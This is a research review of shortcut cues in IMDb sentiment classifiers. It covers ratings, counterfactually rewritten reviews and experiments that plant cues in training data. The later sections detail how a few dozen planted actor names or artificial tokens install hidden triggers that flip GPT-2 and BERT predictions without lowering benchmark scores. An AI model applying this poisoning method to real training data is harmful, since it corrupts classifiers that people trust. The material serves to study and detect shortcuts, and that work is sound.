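Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, looked for patterns across many reviews. They fine-tuned BERT on IMDb and took 2,500 test reviews that it had labelled negative. For each review, they recorded the five words or symbols with the largest gradients, then automatically sorted the reviews into five clusters by these terms. In one cluster, which held 5% of the reviews, the leading terms were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". Of the reviews in this cluster, 98% contained a rating.

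But the cluster included only half of the sample's 245 reviews with a rating. In most of the others, at most one of the five top words was a digit. This suggests that ratings strongly affect BERT's predictions in some reviews and have little effect in others, which fits the deletion results.

Ebert and colleagues found that integrated gradients did poorly at grouping the reviews with ratings, whereas Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that they listed ratings more often than plain gradients did. The two papers used different tasks and different ways of turning gradients into a score for each word. Still, their disagreement is a reason to rely more on edits, which directly measure the effect on a prediction.

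### How much ratings could affect a benchmark score

One can estimate how many predictions on IMDb depend on a typed rating by multiplying the share of reviews that contain a rating by the share of predictions that flip when it is deleted. The table shows the results for a flip rate of 9% and three values for the share of reviews with a rating.

| How the ratings were counted | Coverage | Predictions changed | Number in 25,000 test reviews |
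|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ratings, from Friedman and colleagues | 3.7% | 0.3% | about 80 |
| Search patterns, from Ebert and colleagues | at least 12% | 1.1% | 270 |
| Fragments such as "8/", from Friedman and colleagues | at most 15% | 1.4% | about 340 |

The middle figure is the most direct count. Ebert and colleagues searched the reviews for ratings such as "3 out of 10" and "4 / 10" and found them in at least 12%, spread evenly across the training and test sets and both labels. Friedman and colleagues' low figure leaves out many ratings, and their high figure probably includes some fragments that aren't ratings.

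Accuracy probably changes by less than the share of predictions that flip, because some flips correct a wrong answer. If every flip made a right answer wrong, deleting the ratings would lower BERT's accuracy by 1.1 points at 12% coverage, from 93.2% to about 92.1%. A drop of that size would be small compared with the 43 points by which BERT beats guessing. But it would be more than the 0.4 points that Wang and Manning required for a significant difference between classifiers on IMDb, so it could matter when two models have similar scores.

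The flip rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Its confidence interval is 5% to 16%, so at 12% coverage the share of changed predictions could be from 0.6% to 1.9%. The calculation also assumes that the 100 test reviews are typical of reviews with ratings, and that other models behave like a BERT trained on 5,000 reviews. A model trained on all 25,000 would be trained on five times as many ratings and five times as much prose, so it could depend on ratings either more or less heavily than the smaller model does.

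The estimate also applies only when a model has learned from reviews with ratings and the ratings are then deleted from the test reviews. If researchers removed ratings from the training reviews as well, the model would have to learn from the prose alone and might get better at using it, so the loss could be smaller.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the deletion and replacement tests with a model from 2025 or 2026. Related work studies small edits that flip a label, now usually made by prompting a large language model instead of training an editor. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), edits by OpenAI's GPT-4 flipped 97.2% of IMDb labels, with an average edit size of 0.142 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *iFlip* (2026), three openly available models, the largest of which is LLaMA3.3-70B, revise their edits using feedback. Both papers aim to flip the label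 with a small and natural edit, and an editor can succeed by rewriting the adjectives even if the classifier also depends on ratings.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks a model to classify a paragraph and then make the smallest edit that would change its own answer. In the paper's example, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Using the same procedure on reviews with ratings would show whether the model edits the number. Testing whether the number affects its answer would still require changing the rating alone.

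There is some evidence that ratings remain a prominent pattern for newer classifiers. *Classifier Language Models* (2025) describes a system that combines neighbouring tokens into longer units as it adapts to a task. On film reviews, the units included "7 out of 10", "2/10", "10/10" and a row of asterisks. But they also included "in this movie" and "on dvd", so the fact that a phrase became a unit doesn't mean the classifier relies on it for the label.

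The flip rates for BERT may be a poor guide to models that classify reviews from a prompt. BERT was trained on thousands of labelled reviews in which the rating almost always matched the label. A prompted model that hasn't been fine-tuned on IMDb might give the rating less weight. But it might still follow a contradictory rating because it can interpret "4/10" as a low score.

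## Experiments with reviews rewritten to reverse their sentiment

Changing or deleting a rating tests one cue that researchers already suspect. A broader test reverses a review's sentiment and leaves the suspected cues in place. An editor makes a negative review positive, or a positive one negative, with as few changes as possible. The film, cast and genre stay the same, but the correct label switches, so a classifier that relies on the unchanged parts will still predict the old label.

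A classifier that labels 80% of the original reviews correctly but ignores the edits will label only 20% of the rewritten ones correctly. A classifier that relies entirely on the edited parts should score about 80% on both versions.

### Paid editors and 2,440 reviews

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to edit IMDb reviews. They excluded the longest fifth of the training reviews and drew 2,500 of the rest at random, half of them positive. Two workers rewrote each review, with instructions to make the opposite label fit, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Each rewrite took about five minutes and paid 65 cents.

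The researchers inspected the rewrites over four weeks and rejected about 2%, either because the sentiment had not changed or because the text was spam. That left 60 reviews without an acceptable rewrite. For each of the other 2,440, they picked one rewrite at random, then divided the pairs into 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. They call the mixture of original and rewritten reviews counterfactually augmented data, since each rewrite stands for the review someone might have written with the opposite opinion.

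Two editors rewriting the same review seldom changed the same places. On average, both changed only 25.5% of the positions that at least one of them changed. This overlap was 42% for reviews of up to 50 words and 16% for the longest ones. There are evidently many ways to reverse the sentiment of a long review, and any one rewrite may leave some of the original praise or complaint in place.

All 2,440 reviews come from the training half of IMDb, and Kaushik and colleagues don't mention keeping films separate when they divided the reviews into training and test sets. Reviews of the same film may therefore appear in both sets, an overlap that IMDb's original split prevents so that memorising films doesn't help. If films do overlap, a character's name could help a classifier label the original test reviews but lead it to mislabel the rewritten ones.

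### Accuracy on both versions

The researchers compared five kinds of classifier. The SVM and Naive Bayes are bag-of-words classifiers. The Bi-LSTM is a neural network without pretraining that processes the words in both directions. The fourth classifier feeds the output of ELMo, a pretrained language model older than BERT, into a similar network, and the fifth is BERT. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of original test reviews that the classifier labelled correctly, followed by the percentage for rewritten reviews.

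| Training reviews | SVM | Naive Bayes | Bi-LSTM | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 / 51.0 | 74.9 / 47.3 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 81.9 / 66.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,700 rewritten | 58.3 / 91.2 | 50.9 / 88.7 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 63.8 / 82.0 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 / 87.3 | 86.1 / 91.2 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 85.0 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 / 54.3 | 82.4 / 48.2 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 82.4 / 61.1 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
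| 19,000 original | 87.8 / 60.9 | 84.3 / 42.8 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 86.5 / 64.3 | 93.2 / 88.3 |
| 19,000 original, 1,700 rewritten | 87.8 / 76.2 | 85.2 / 48.4 | 88.7 / 79.5 | 88.3 / 84.6 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

Trained on 1,700 original reviews, the SVM scored 51% on the rewritten ones, no better than guessing. It would have scored 20% if its answers had stayed the same, so the edits changed many of them, but far too few. Training on more original reviews didn't reliably help. When Naive Bayes's training set grew to 19,000, its accuracy rose nine points on the originals but fell nearly five on the rewrites, to below chance.

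BERT's score fell by only about five points between the two versions. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that pretraining may have helped, because the misleading patterns in film reviews might not hold in BERT's much larger pretraining text. BERT can also use word order, which matters for some of the edits. One editor turned praise for a fantastic underground world into disappointment by adding that it was "supposed to be" fantastic. A bag-of-words classifier may well still label that passage positive because it contains "fantastic", even if the classifier uses no artifacts. The low SVM scores therefore reflect both reliance on unrelated words and an inability to interpret the edits.

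The rewritten reviews have their own regularities. An SVM trained on them scored 91.2% on other rewrites, 11 points more than an SVM trained and tested on originals. Editors tended to insert plain words such as "great", "best" and "bad", which probably made their reviews easier to classify. BERT also distinguished rewrites from originals 77.3% of the time.

A further experiment measured how well the unchanged text predicts a review's label. The researchers took the original training reviews, deleted the passages that editors had changed, trained classifiers on the rest, and tested them on complete original reviews. The remaining text fits either label, since it appears in both versions of the review. The Bi-LSTM still scored 60.2%, Naive Bayes 59.1% and the SVM 57.8%, while ELMo and BERT stayed at about 50%. Some of the accuracy above 50% could come from genre words and names, and some from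 sentiment that the editor did not need to change.

### How "horror" loses its weight

Kaushik and colleagues inspected the weight of each word in the linear classifiers. Classifiers trained on only one version of the reviews gave large weights to words with little connection to sentiment. In the original data, "romantic", "life" and "especially" counted as positive, and "horror", "script" and "minutes" as negative. When the classifiers were trained on both versions together, these words were no longer among the strongest predictors.

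The purity of "horror" falls because editors keep the word when they reverse a review's sentiment, since the film's genre doesn't change. Suppose "horror" occurs in 100 original reviews, 70 of them negative. It stays in all 100 rewrites, of which 70 are now positive. The combined data contains 100 positive and 100 negative reviews with "horror", so the word's purity has fallen from 70% to 50%, without anyone having to identify it as a suspect word beforehand. "Terrible" keeps its purity because editors remove it when they make a review positive.

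The cancellation works only for words that editors leave unchanged. Kaushik and colleagues write that editors never changed the irrelevant words, but "even" is both on their list of irrelevant words and among the words that editors most often inserted or removed. One editor made a review negative by adding "or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes", which brings back the association between lengths of time and complaints that Friedman and colleagues found in IMDb.

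It may seem odd that a classifier would use genre at all when sentiment words are available. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation based on linear regression. Let *x*₁ be the sentiment a review expresses and *x*₂ its genre, both treated as numbers. A hidden factor *z* affects both, and the label *y* depends only on the sentiment. In the simplest version,

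*x*₁ = *z* + *u*₁, *x*₂ = *z* + *u*₂, *y* = *x*₁ + *u*₃

where *z* and the three *u* terms are independent random quantities with a variance of 1. If the program measures sentiment exactly, the best weights are 1 for sentiment and 0 for genre. If its measurement of sentiment contains random error with variance *s*, the best weights become

sentiment: 3 / (3 + 2*s*)  genre: *s* / (3 + 2*s*)

When *s* is 1, these are 0.6 and 0.2. When *s* is 3, they are both one third. The worse a program is at measuring sentiment, the more useful genre becomes as a substitute. Rewriting makes every genre appear equally often with each label, so the best weight for genre is zero however large the error.

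The model fits the gap between the SVM and BERT, though its authors concede that the step from two numbers to real text is speculative. They tested one consequence by replacing parts of the training reviews with random words. When they replaced the passages that people had marked as carrying the sentiment, an SVM lost about 11 points on IMDb and 28.7 on Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses. When they replaced everything else, it lost about 10 points on IMDb but gained 1.5 on Yelp. The rest of a film review thus helped the SVM classify other film reviews but slightly hurt its performance on Yelp.

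### The IMDb contrast set

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers write the edits instead of paid members of the public. They argue that the people who know a task best should decide what to vary, because the distinctions are hard to explain to others. A contrast set consists of a text and slightly altered versions of it, most of which have a different correct label. For IMDb, three researchers spent about 70 hours rewriting and checking the same 488 test reviews that the paid editors had rewritten, plus 100 validation reviews. The researchers didn't use a classifier's mistakes to guide the edits, because that would have tailored the test to one model.

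BERT scored 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the rewrites. Members of the team who hadn't written the edits labelled at least 100 reviews in both versions. They scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the rewrites, so BERT's drop wasn't simply because the rewrites were harder or more confusing.

The size of BERT's drop depended on who edited the reviews. In the earlier experiment, a BERT model with almost the same accuracy on the originals got 88.3% on the paid editors' versions, four points more than on the researchers' versions of the same reviews.

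Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the percentage of contrast sets in which a model labels every text correctly, including the original. Each IMDb set has one original and one rewrite. A classifier that ignores the edits would average 50% accuracy over the two versions but have a consistency of 0%, and random guessing would give a consistency of 25%. BERT's consistency was 77.8%.

BERT misclassified 6.2% of the original reviews and 15.8% of the edited ones, and it made at least one error in 22.2% of the pairs. The two error rates add up to 22.0%, which is almost the same figure (the difference is perhaps due to rounding), so hardly any pair contains two errors. Since the two versions have opposite labels, a single error means that BERT gave the same answer to both. In roughly 16% of pairs, BERT classified the original correctly and gave the same answer to the edited version,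 where it was wrong. A classifier that relied on the unchanged text would be expected to behave this way, but so would one that missed a subtle edit.

### One rewrite in detail

One of the shorter rewrites shows why it is hard to tell what causes such an error. In the original, negative review, the writer had "quite high hopes" for a film despite "a bad review in the paper". He or she was "extremely tolerant", sat through the whole film and "felt quite sick by the end". The editor made the review positive by replacing "tolerant" with "amused" and "sick" with "happy", and left the other 33 words unchanged.

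Any cue among those 33 words favours the same label in both versions, so a classifier can get both right only if the two new words change its answer. The word "bad" makes this a good test because it usually appears in negative reviews, but here it expresses a newspaper's opinion, which the reviewer may not share.

However, a classifier can pass this test without much understanding. "Sick" and "happy" are surface cues too, so a bag-of-words classifier with suitable weights could label both versions correctly. Failure is also ambiguous, because a classifier that labels the new version negative may have relied on "bad" or on "sat through the entire film". The second phrase usually implies boredom, and people do use it to complain, so it isn't an artifact. The editor left real negative sentiment in a review that now counts as positive.

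Editors can also change an artifact along with the sentiment. In another review of a collection of 11 short films, the editor kept the name of the director Y. Chahine, so a classifier that had learned to associate the name with one label could not use it to tell the versions apart. But the editor also changed "rich" to "low budgeted" to make the review negative. This change would help a classifier that had learned to treat "low budget" as a negative cue, as the counts in IMDb would lead it to do.

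### Editors changed the ratings too

Written ratings have the same problem. Kaushik and colleagues list "changing ratings" as one of the eight common types of edit. In their example, a rating of "3 stars out of 10" is changed to 8. A classifier that uses only the rating will be right on both versions, so these pairs can't show that a classifier relies on ratings and may even hide it. Training on both versions doesn't weaken the cue either, because high ratings still go with positive reviews and low ones with negative reviews, whereas "horror" appears under both labels after the rewriting.

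Kaushik and colleagues don't count how many ratings the editors changed. An editor who overlooked one would have produced a review whose rating contradicts its text. Gardner and colleagues don't describe a rule for ratings, but they required each rewrite to be coherent, which would normally mean changing the rating. The edits by Pezeshkpour and colleagues are better evidence about ratings because they changed only the ratings.

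### Does training on rewritten pairs help elsewhere?

If rewritten pairs remove misleading cues, classifiers trained on them should also do better on text from other sources. Kaushik and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on either 3,400 original reviews or a mixed set of 3,400, half of them rewritten. BERT's accuracy was higher with the mixed set, rising from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets, and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp. Across five classifiers and three sources, training on the mixed set gave better results in 14 of 15 comparisons.

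In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with a different set of tweets, again keeping the amount of training data equal. BERT's F1 score, averaged over both labels, rose from 0.83 to 0.85 on the tweets and fell from 0.89 to 0.85 on original IMDb reviews. A bag-of-words classifier improved much more on the tweets, from 0.58 to 0.74, presumably because it had depended more on words that are useful only for films. "Script" was among its strongest features before it was trained on the rewrites, and emotive words became more prominent afterwards.

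Results on other tasks are less encouraging. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested the method on SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. Adding rewritten examples helped, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones, and it could make models worse on examples designed to be difficult.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, blame the narrow range of edits. Any feature that editors leave unchanged looks irrelevant, even if it helps determine the label. In one example, an editor contradicts a sentence about two children eating by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model trained on many such edits learns to attend to verbs and may miss the contradiction when "two" becomes "three".

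They worked this out for a linear model in which the genuine and the spurious features are equally strong. If the edited features account for less than about 77% of the genuine signal, training on the rewrites gives a larger error than training without them. The effect also appeared in an experiment with RoBERTa on the same sentence-pair task. Training on edits that only insert words raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it on word replacements from 75.2% to 67.8%.

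Rewriting can also strengthen an artifact. In the sentence pairs, words such as "not" were already associated with the label "contradiction", and editors often added such words when they needed a contradiction. On examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, models trained on the rewrites scored about eight points lower than models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

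Joshi and He's argument also applies to film reviews, though they didn't test any. Sen and colleagues found that 98% of the IMDb rewrites add or remove emotive words. If editors mostly swap adjectives, a complaint such as "sat through the entire film" appears under both labels, and a classifier will learn to ignore it. But three quarters of the rewrites also change a negation and 39% change a hedging word, so the edits vary. The gains on product reviews and tweets suggest that, for the sentiment models of the time, the benefit of neutralising film vocabulary outweighed the loss of such cues.

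It is unclear whether the gains justified the expense. IMDb labels come free with users' scores, so the practical alternative to 1,700 rewrites is the rest of the dataset, not another 1,700 originals. Kaushik and colleagues don't report how these two options compare on text from outside the dataset. Stronger pretraining may also leave less to gain from rewrites. In Joshi and He's sentence-pair experiments, rewrites raised BERT's accuracy on a second dataset by half a percentage point, which is within the noise, and lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

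### Rewrites by language models

Automatic rewriting would remove most of the cost of rewriting reviews by hand, but early attempts produced poor training data. In 2020, Kaushik and colleagues compared human rewrites with the output of several programs that convert positive text to negative and vice versa. BERT scored 4.9 to 21.5 points higher on Amazon reviews and 1.9 to 9.5 points higher on Yelp when trained on the human rewrites.

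Later programs produced rewrites that came much closer to human ones as training data. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed more than minimal edits to get more varied language, and in some settings its rewrites were better training data than human ones. *CREST* (2023) found that human rewrites of IMDb reviews helped on every outside dataset it tested. Automatic rewrites equal to 4% of IMDb helped more, but accuracy on outside data began to fall when the share reached 85%. This fits Joshi and He's explanation, since a program that repeats the same few kinds of edit adds little variety as the number of rewrites grows.

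In a similar comparison from 2026, *iFlip* reports that a classifier trained only on original IMDb reviews scored 77.9% on originals and 50.1% on human rewrites. Adding human rewrites to the training data raised these scores to 92.7% and 91.3%. Rewrites by OLMo2-7B, a small open model, gave 93.1% and 90.1% when the model received feedback on which words had most influenced a classifier. When the feedback was written comments, the score on human rewrites was only 72.0%. The classifiers trained with rewrites also had more training text than the one trained only on originals, which may explain part of the improvement.

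OLMo2-7B stops editing a review once a BERT classifier's prediction changes, whereas the human editors had to satisfy a reader. Changing only "4/10" to "8/10" would count as a success if it changed BERT's prediction. Other methods simply prompt a model to reverse the sentiment. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives GPT-4o the example of turning "I love this movie" into "I dislike this movie", which is the kind of single-word swap that Joshi and He warn about.

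Reviews rewritten by language models also make easier tests. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, a classifier scored 84.8% on the researchers' IMDb contrast set, with a consistency of 81.6%. On rewrites by GPT-4o, it scored 95.4%, with a consistency of 93.2%, and did slightly better than on the original reviews. A high score on such rewrites is therefore weak evidence that a classifier doesn't rely on shortcuts.

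No one appears to have published results for language models from 2025 or 2026 on either set of human rewrites. Researchers still test such models on the original reviews. *LAMP* (2025) reports 96% for both GPT-4.1-mini and Mistral Large without training examples, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses 10,000 original test reviews to compare 12 models, including GPT-5-chat and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. *Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (2026) applies the rewriting design to political posts, with GPT-4.1-mini and two 8-billion-parameter models.

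Models that classify from a prompt, without training on IMDb labels, might lose little accuracy on the rewritten reviews. But IMDb reviews have been on the web for years, often next to their scores. A model that had memorised a review and its score could give the rewritten version the original label for that reason alone.

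## Experiments that plant a cue in the training data

Edited and rewritten reviews show how a model responds to a change, but not which shortcuts it could have learned from its training data. If a classifier mislabels a favourable review that mentions Uwe Boll, the cause may be the name, a sarcastic sentence or a phrase that nobody has counted. Researchers can narrow this down by planting a cue themselves. They choose a word that has no bearing on the label, insert it into some training texts so that it predicts one label, and train a model on the result. They then know what shortcut the planted word makes available, how many texts support it and how many contradict it. They can also compare models trained with different coverage or purity of the cue.

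### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in IMDb reviews. They built the modified dataset, called ActorCorr, as follows:

1. Find people's names in the reviews with a name-recognition program, keeping those with a first name and a surname.
2. Estimate each person's gender from the first name.
3. Turn each name into a slot, along with later mentions by first name or surname alone.
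4. Cut each review to two sentences, chosen around a name if there is one.
5. In a small share of the training reviews, fill the slots with a "good" name if the review is positive and a "bad" name if it is negative, matching the gender of the original.

The training set has 24,862 of these excerpts. Each model had one good name and one bad name, taken from one of four pairs: Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler, Meryl Streep and Kristen Stewart, Tom Hanks and Nicolas Cage, and Cate Blanchett and Megan Fox. The test set has about 10,000 reviews, each in three versions, one with the original name, one with the good name and one with the bad name.

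Eshuijs and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to answer "A" for negative or "B" for positive. The table shows the percentage of test reviews it labelled correctly when 0.3% of the training reviews, about 72, contained a planted name. (The paper misprints this share as 0.03% in one place.) Each figure is an average over four models, one for each pair of names.

| | Good name | Original name | Bad name |
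|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| Negative reviews | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

The bad name lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 30 points, and the good name lowered it on negative reviews by 36 points, an average drop of 33 points. Only the name differs between versions of a review, so it must have caused the change.

An ordinary test set would not reveal this problem, because the names help when they agree with the label. The good name raised accuracy on positive reviews by 13 points, and the bad name raised it on negative reviews by 17. If 0.3% of the test reviews contained the names, always with their usual labels, the benchmark score would rise by about 0.05 points.

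### How many reviews it takes

The effect depends heavily on coverage. The next table shows how many points of accuracy GPT-2 lost on negative reviews when the good name replaced the original.

| Good name | 0.1% of training reviews | 0.3% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Freeman | 15.9 | 24.1 | 81.8 |
| Meryl Streep | 0.8 | 51.3 | 67.8 |
| Tom Hanks | 0.1 | 41.0 | 70.3 |
| Cate Blanchett | 14.9 | 29.6 | 73.1 |

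With the name in 1% of the training reviews, or about 250, the four models labelled between 93% and 99% of negative reviews containing it as positive.

Eshuijs and colleagues describe the average impact as already significant at 0.1% coverage, or about 25 reviews, but on negative reviews nearly all of it came from two of the four names. They trained only one model for each combination of name and coverage, so some of the variation may be chance. It may also be because some reviewers had already mentioned these actors. They don't describe removing those mentions, and a few negative reviews that mention Tom Hanks would noticeably dilute 25 planted positive ones.

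To vary purity, the researchers kept coverage at 0.1% and let some of the planted names appear with the other label. At 80% purity, about five of the 25 reviews with a name had the other label, and accuracy still fell by 4 points on average when a name contradicted the label. So a cue can affect a model even if it doesn't always match the label. But at this coverage, even names that always appeared with one label varied so much in their effects that the average is a poor guide to the effect of any one name.

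### How GPT-2 turns a name into a label

Eshuijs and colleagues also traced how the name affects the answer inside the model. GPT-2 splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each. Twelve layers update these numbers in turn. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The model computes its answer from the numbers for the last token, so attention heads must copy information about the name to that token.

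To find out which heads do so, the researchers used path patching, a technique that swaps parts of one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on a positive review with the bad name.
2. Run it on the same review with a random name of the same gender and number of tokens, and save the output of every head and block.
3. Repeat the run with the bad name, but replace the output of one head or block with the saved version.
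4. Measure how much the gap between the scores for "A" and "B" changes.

A large change means that the replaced part carried some of the name's effect. The researchers also control which later parts of the model receive the replacement, so they can distinguish a head that affects the answer directly from one that acts through another head.

The researchers averaged the results over 200 reviews. The largest direct effect came from one head in the last layer, followed by two in the layer before it. They call these "Label Heads". The main one gave more weight to the bad name than to random names, and its output pushed the answer further towards "negative". No feed-forward block had much direct effect, but the one in the first layer had the largest indirect effect through the Label Heads.

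The researchers propose that early blocks add information to the name, and a few late heads use it to push the prediction towards one label. The patching supports this route but doesn't show what the early blocks add. The researchers draw on other studies to explain that step, which found that such blocks retrieve facts about the people and things a text mentions.

Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model makes "premature decisions" before processing the whole text. GPT-2 works from left to right, so the numbers it computes at the name can't reflect later words. If a review begins with Adam Sandler's name, the Label Heads take the same information from the name whether the review goes on to praise or condemn the film. The name biases the final answer, but that answer comes from the last token, which also receives information from the rest of the review.

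The researchers then tested how much of the effect this circuit (the first feed-forward block and the Label Heads) could reproduce. They ran the model on reviews with a random name and inserted only the circuit's activity from the run with the bad name.

| | Random name | Bad name | Random name with the bad name's circuit | Share of effect reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 83.1 | 63.5 | 72.1 | 57% |
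| Negative reviews | 72.2 | 88.8 | 83.6 | 69% |

The circuit therefore accounts for more than half of the effect, and the rest must come from outside it. Repeating the analysis with other names identified similar layers and some of the same heads, including the main one. A few heads carried most of the effect when the planted name was common, but when it was rare, the effect was spread over more of the model, and the most important head hardly distinguished the planted name from a random one.

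Disabling the heads that pushed most strongly towards a label reduced the average accuracy drop from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than one point. The reported accuracies match those of the model trained on Tom Hanks and Nicolas Cage, so the result covers only one pair of names. With the heads disabled, the bad name lowered accuracy on positive reviews by only 0.8 points, but the good name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11.3. The researchers note that later heads can compensate for disabled ones, and that harder cases may need more precise changes to the model.

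### Using planted tokens to test explanations

Planted cues can also test methods that explain predictions by scoring words. These methods often disagree on ordinary reviews, where no one knows which words decided the prediction. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, solved this by inserting artificial tokens that occur nowhere else. They used IMDb, SST2 (short passages from film reviews) and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

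They planted three kinds of cue:

- **Single token:** one token goes with the positive label and another with the negative label.
- **Token in context:** these tokens predict the label only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** two tokens always occur together, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The two-token cues resemble ratings such as "3 out of 10", where the "3" by itself is weak evidence of the label. The researchers also put one of the two tokens alone into some ordinary texts without changing their labels, so that a model couldn't predict the label from that token alone.

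Each planted example was a random text with the tokens inserted and a label determined by the tokens, regardless of what the text said. Adding these examples made each dataset 20% larger. Models trained on the enlarged datasets scored at least 99.7% on new planted examples, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. Learning the tokens was therefore both necessary and sufficient for a high score on these examples. Accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by at most 0.6 points, so the benchmark would again not have revealed the shortcut.

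Bastings and colleagues then checked how many of the planted tokens each method ranked at the top. The table gives the percentages for IMDb with BERT and with an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the prediction.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered |
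|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 99 | 87 | 96 | 100 | 50 | 52 |
| Gradient, mean | 41 | 38 | 41 | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Gradient times input | 59 | 35 | 50 | 100 | 35 | 81 |
| Integrated gradients | 99 | 62 | 61 | 100 | 71 | 79 |
| LIME | 99 | 77 | 71 | 100 | 66 | 80 |

The results for integrated gradients use the mask token as the baseline for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM. With the padding token as the baseline for BERT, the method found only 28% of the planted single tokens.

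The difference between the top two rows comes from how the gradient for a word, which is a vector, is reduced to a single score. Taking the vector's length (its Euclidean norm) keeps large values of either sign, whereas taking the mean lets positive and negative values cancel out. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used the mean in their work on artifacts, which may help explain why their ranking of methods on real ratings differed from that of Ebert and colleagues.

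No method was best for both models, and success on a single token didn't guarantee success on a pair. Gradient times input found 100% of the single tokens in the LSTM but only 35% of the tokens in context. Anyone using such a method to look for unknown artifacts would do well to plant one first, in the same model and dataset, and check that the method finds it. Even then, the method may still miss a natural phrase that only makes a label more likely, since that is harder to find than a planted token that determines the label.

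Eshuijs and colleagues ran a similar test on their planted names. Their method scores a word by how much label information the late heads take from it. It separated planted names from random ones more clearly than LIME or integrated gradients did, and needed only one run of the model. But they didn't compare it with the length of the plain gradient, the method that had worked best for BERT.

### Cues that are harder to spot

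Real artifacts are often less conspicuous than artificial tokens. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted subtler cues in Yelp reviews and two other datasets. For one cue, they removed the word "honestly" from all the reviews, then inserted it at a rate that rose with the star rating, from 0% of one-star reviews to 25% of two-star reviews and so on up to 100% of five-star reviews.

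If the five ratings are equally common, "honestly" has a coverage of 50% but a purity of only 40%, compared with 20% by chance. ActorCorr tested the opposite case, in which names are rare but nearly always go with one label.

The other cues on Yelp were:

- any of 15 phrases that mean roughly "honestly"
- a sentence saying that the reviewer wrote the review in a certain country or city, with countries more common at higher ratings
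- formal or casual language
- the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway

For the last two, the researchers had a language model, Llama2-70B, rewrite the reviews.

They fine-tuned BERT and three Llama models on these data and tested them twice, once with the cue distributed as in training and once with the pattern reversed. The table shows how far the average F1 score across the five ratings fell between the two tests, on a scale of 0 to 100.

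| Cue on Yelp | BERT | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 31 | 4 | 56 | 10 |
| Phrases like "honestly" | 20 | 6 | 14 | 1 |
| Country or city | 33 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Formal or casual | 22 | 3 | 10 | 25 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 33 | 5 | 13 | 8 |

The countries and cities in the test reviews didn't appear in the training reviews, so BERT had learned to use the difference between countries and cities, not just specific names. A sentiment classifier might likewise apply what it has learned about one action star to another, though this experiment didn't test that.

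Larger models weren't reliably less dependent on the planted cue. Llama2-13B scored 72 when "honestly" followed the training pattern and 16 when the pattern was reversed, the largest drop in the table. Llama2-7B dropped only from 51 to 47. But BERT scored 63 when the pattern held, so Llama2-7B's small drop may be partly because it had learned less from the training data.

Zhou and colleagues also lowered the probability of inserting "honestly" by the same factor at every rating, which reduces coverage but leaves purity at 40%. In most cases, the models' scores then fell less when the pattern was reversed, mainly because the cue was less common.

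None of the three training methods tested that were designed to resist shortcuts worked for every cue. One of them, A2R, selects whole sentences and bases its prediction on them. The country and city cue barely affected it, perhaps because that cue has its own sentence. When the cue was an author's style, which runs through the entire review, A2R's score fell from 49 to 13.

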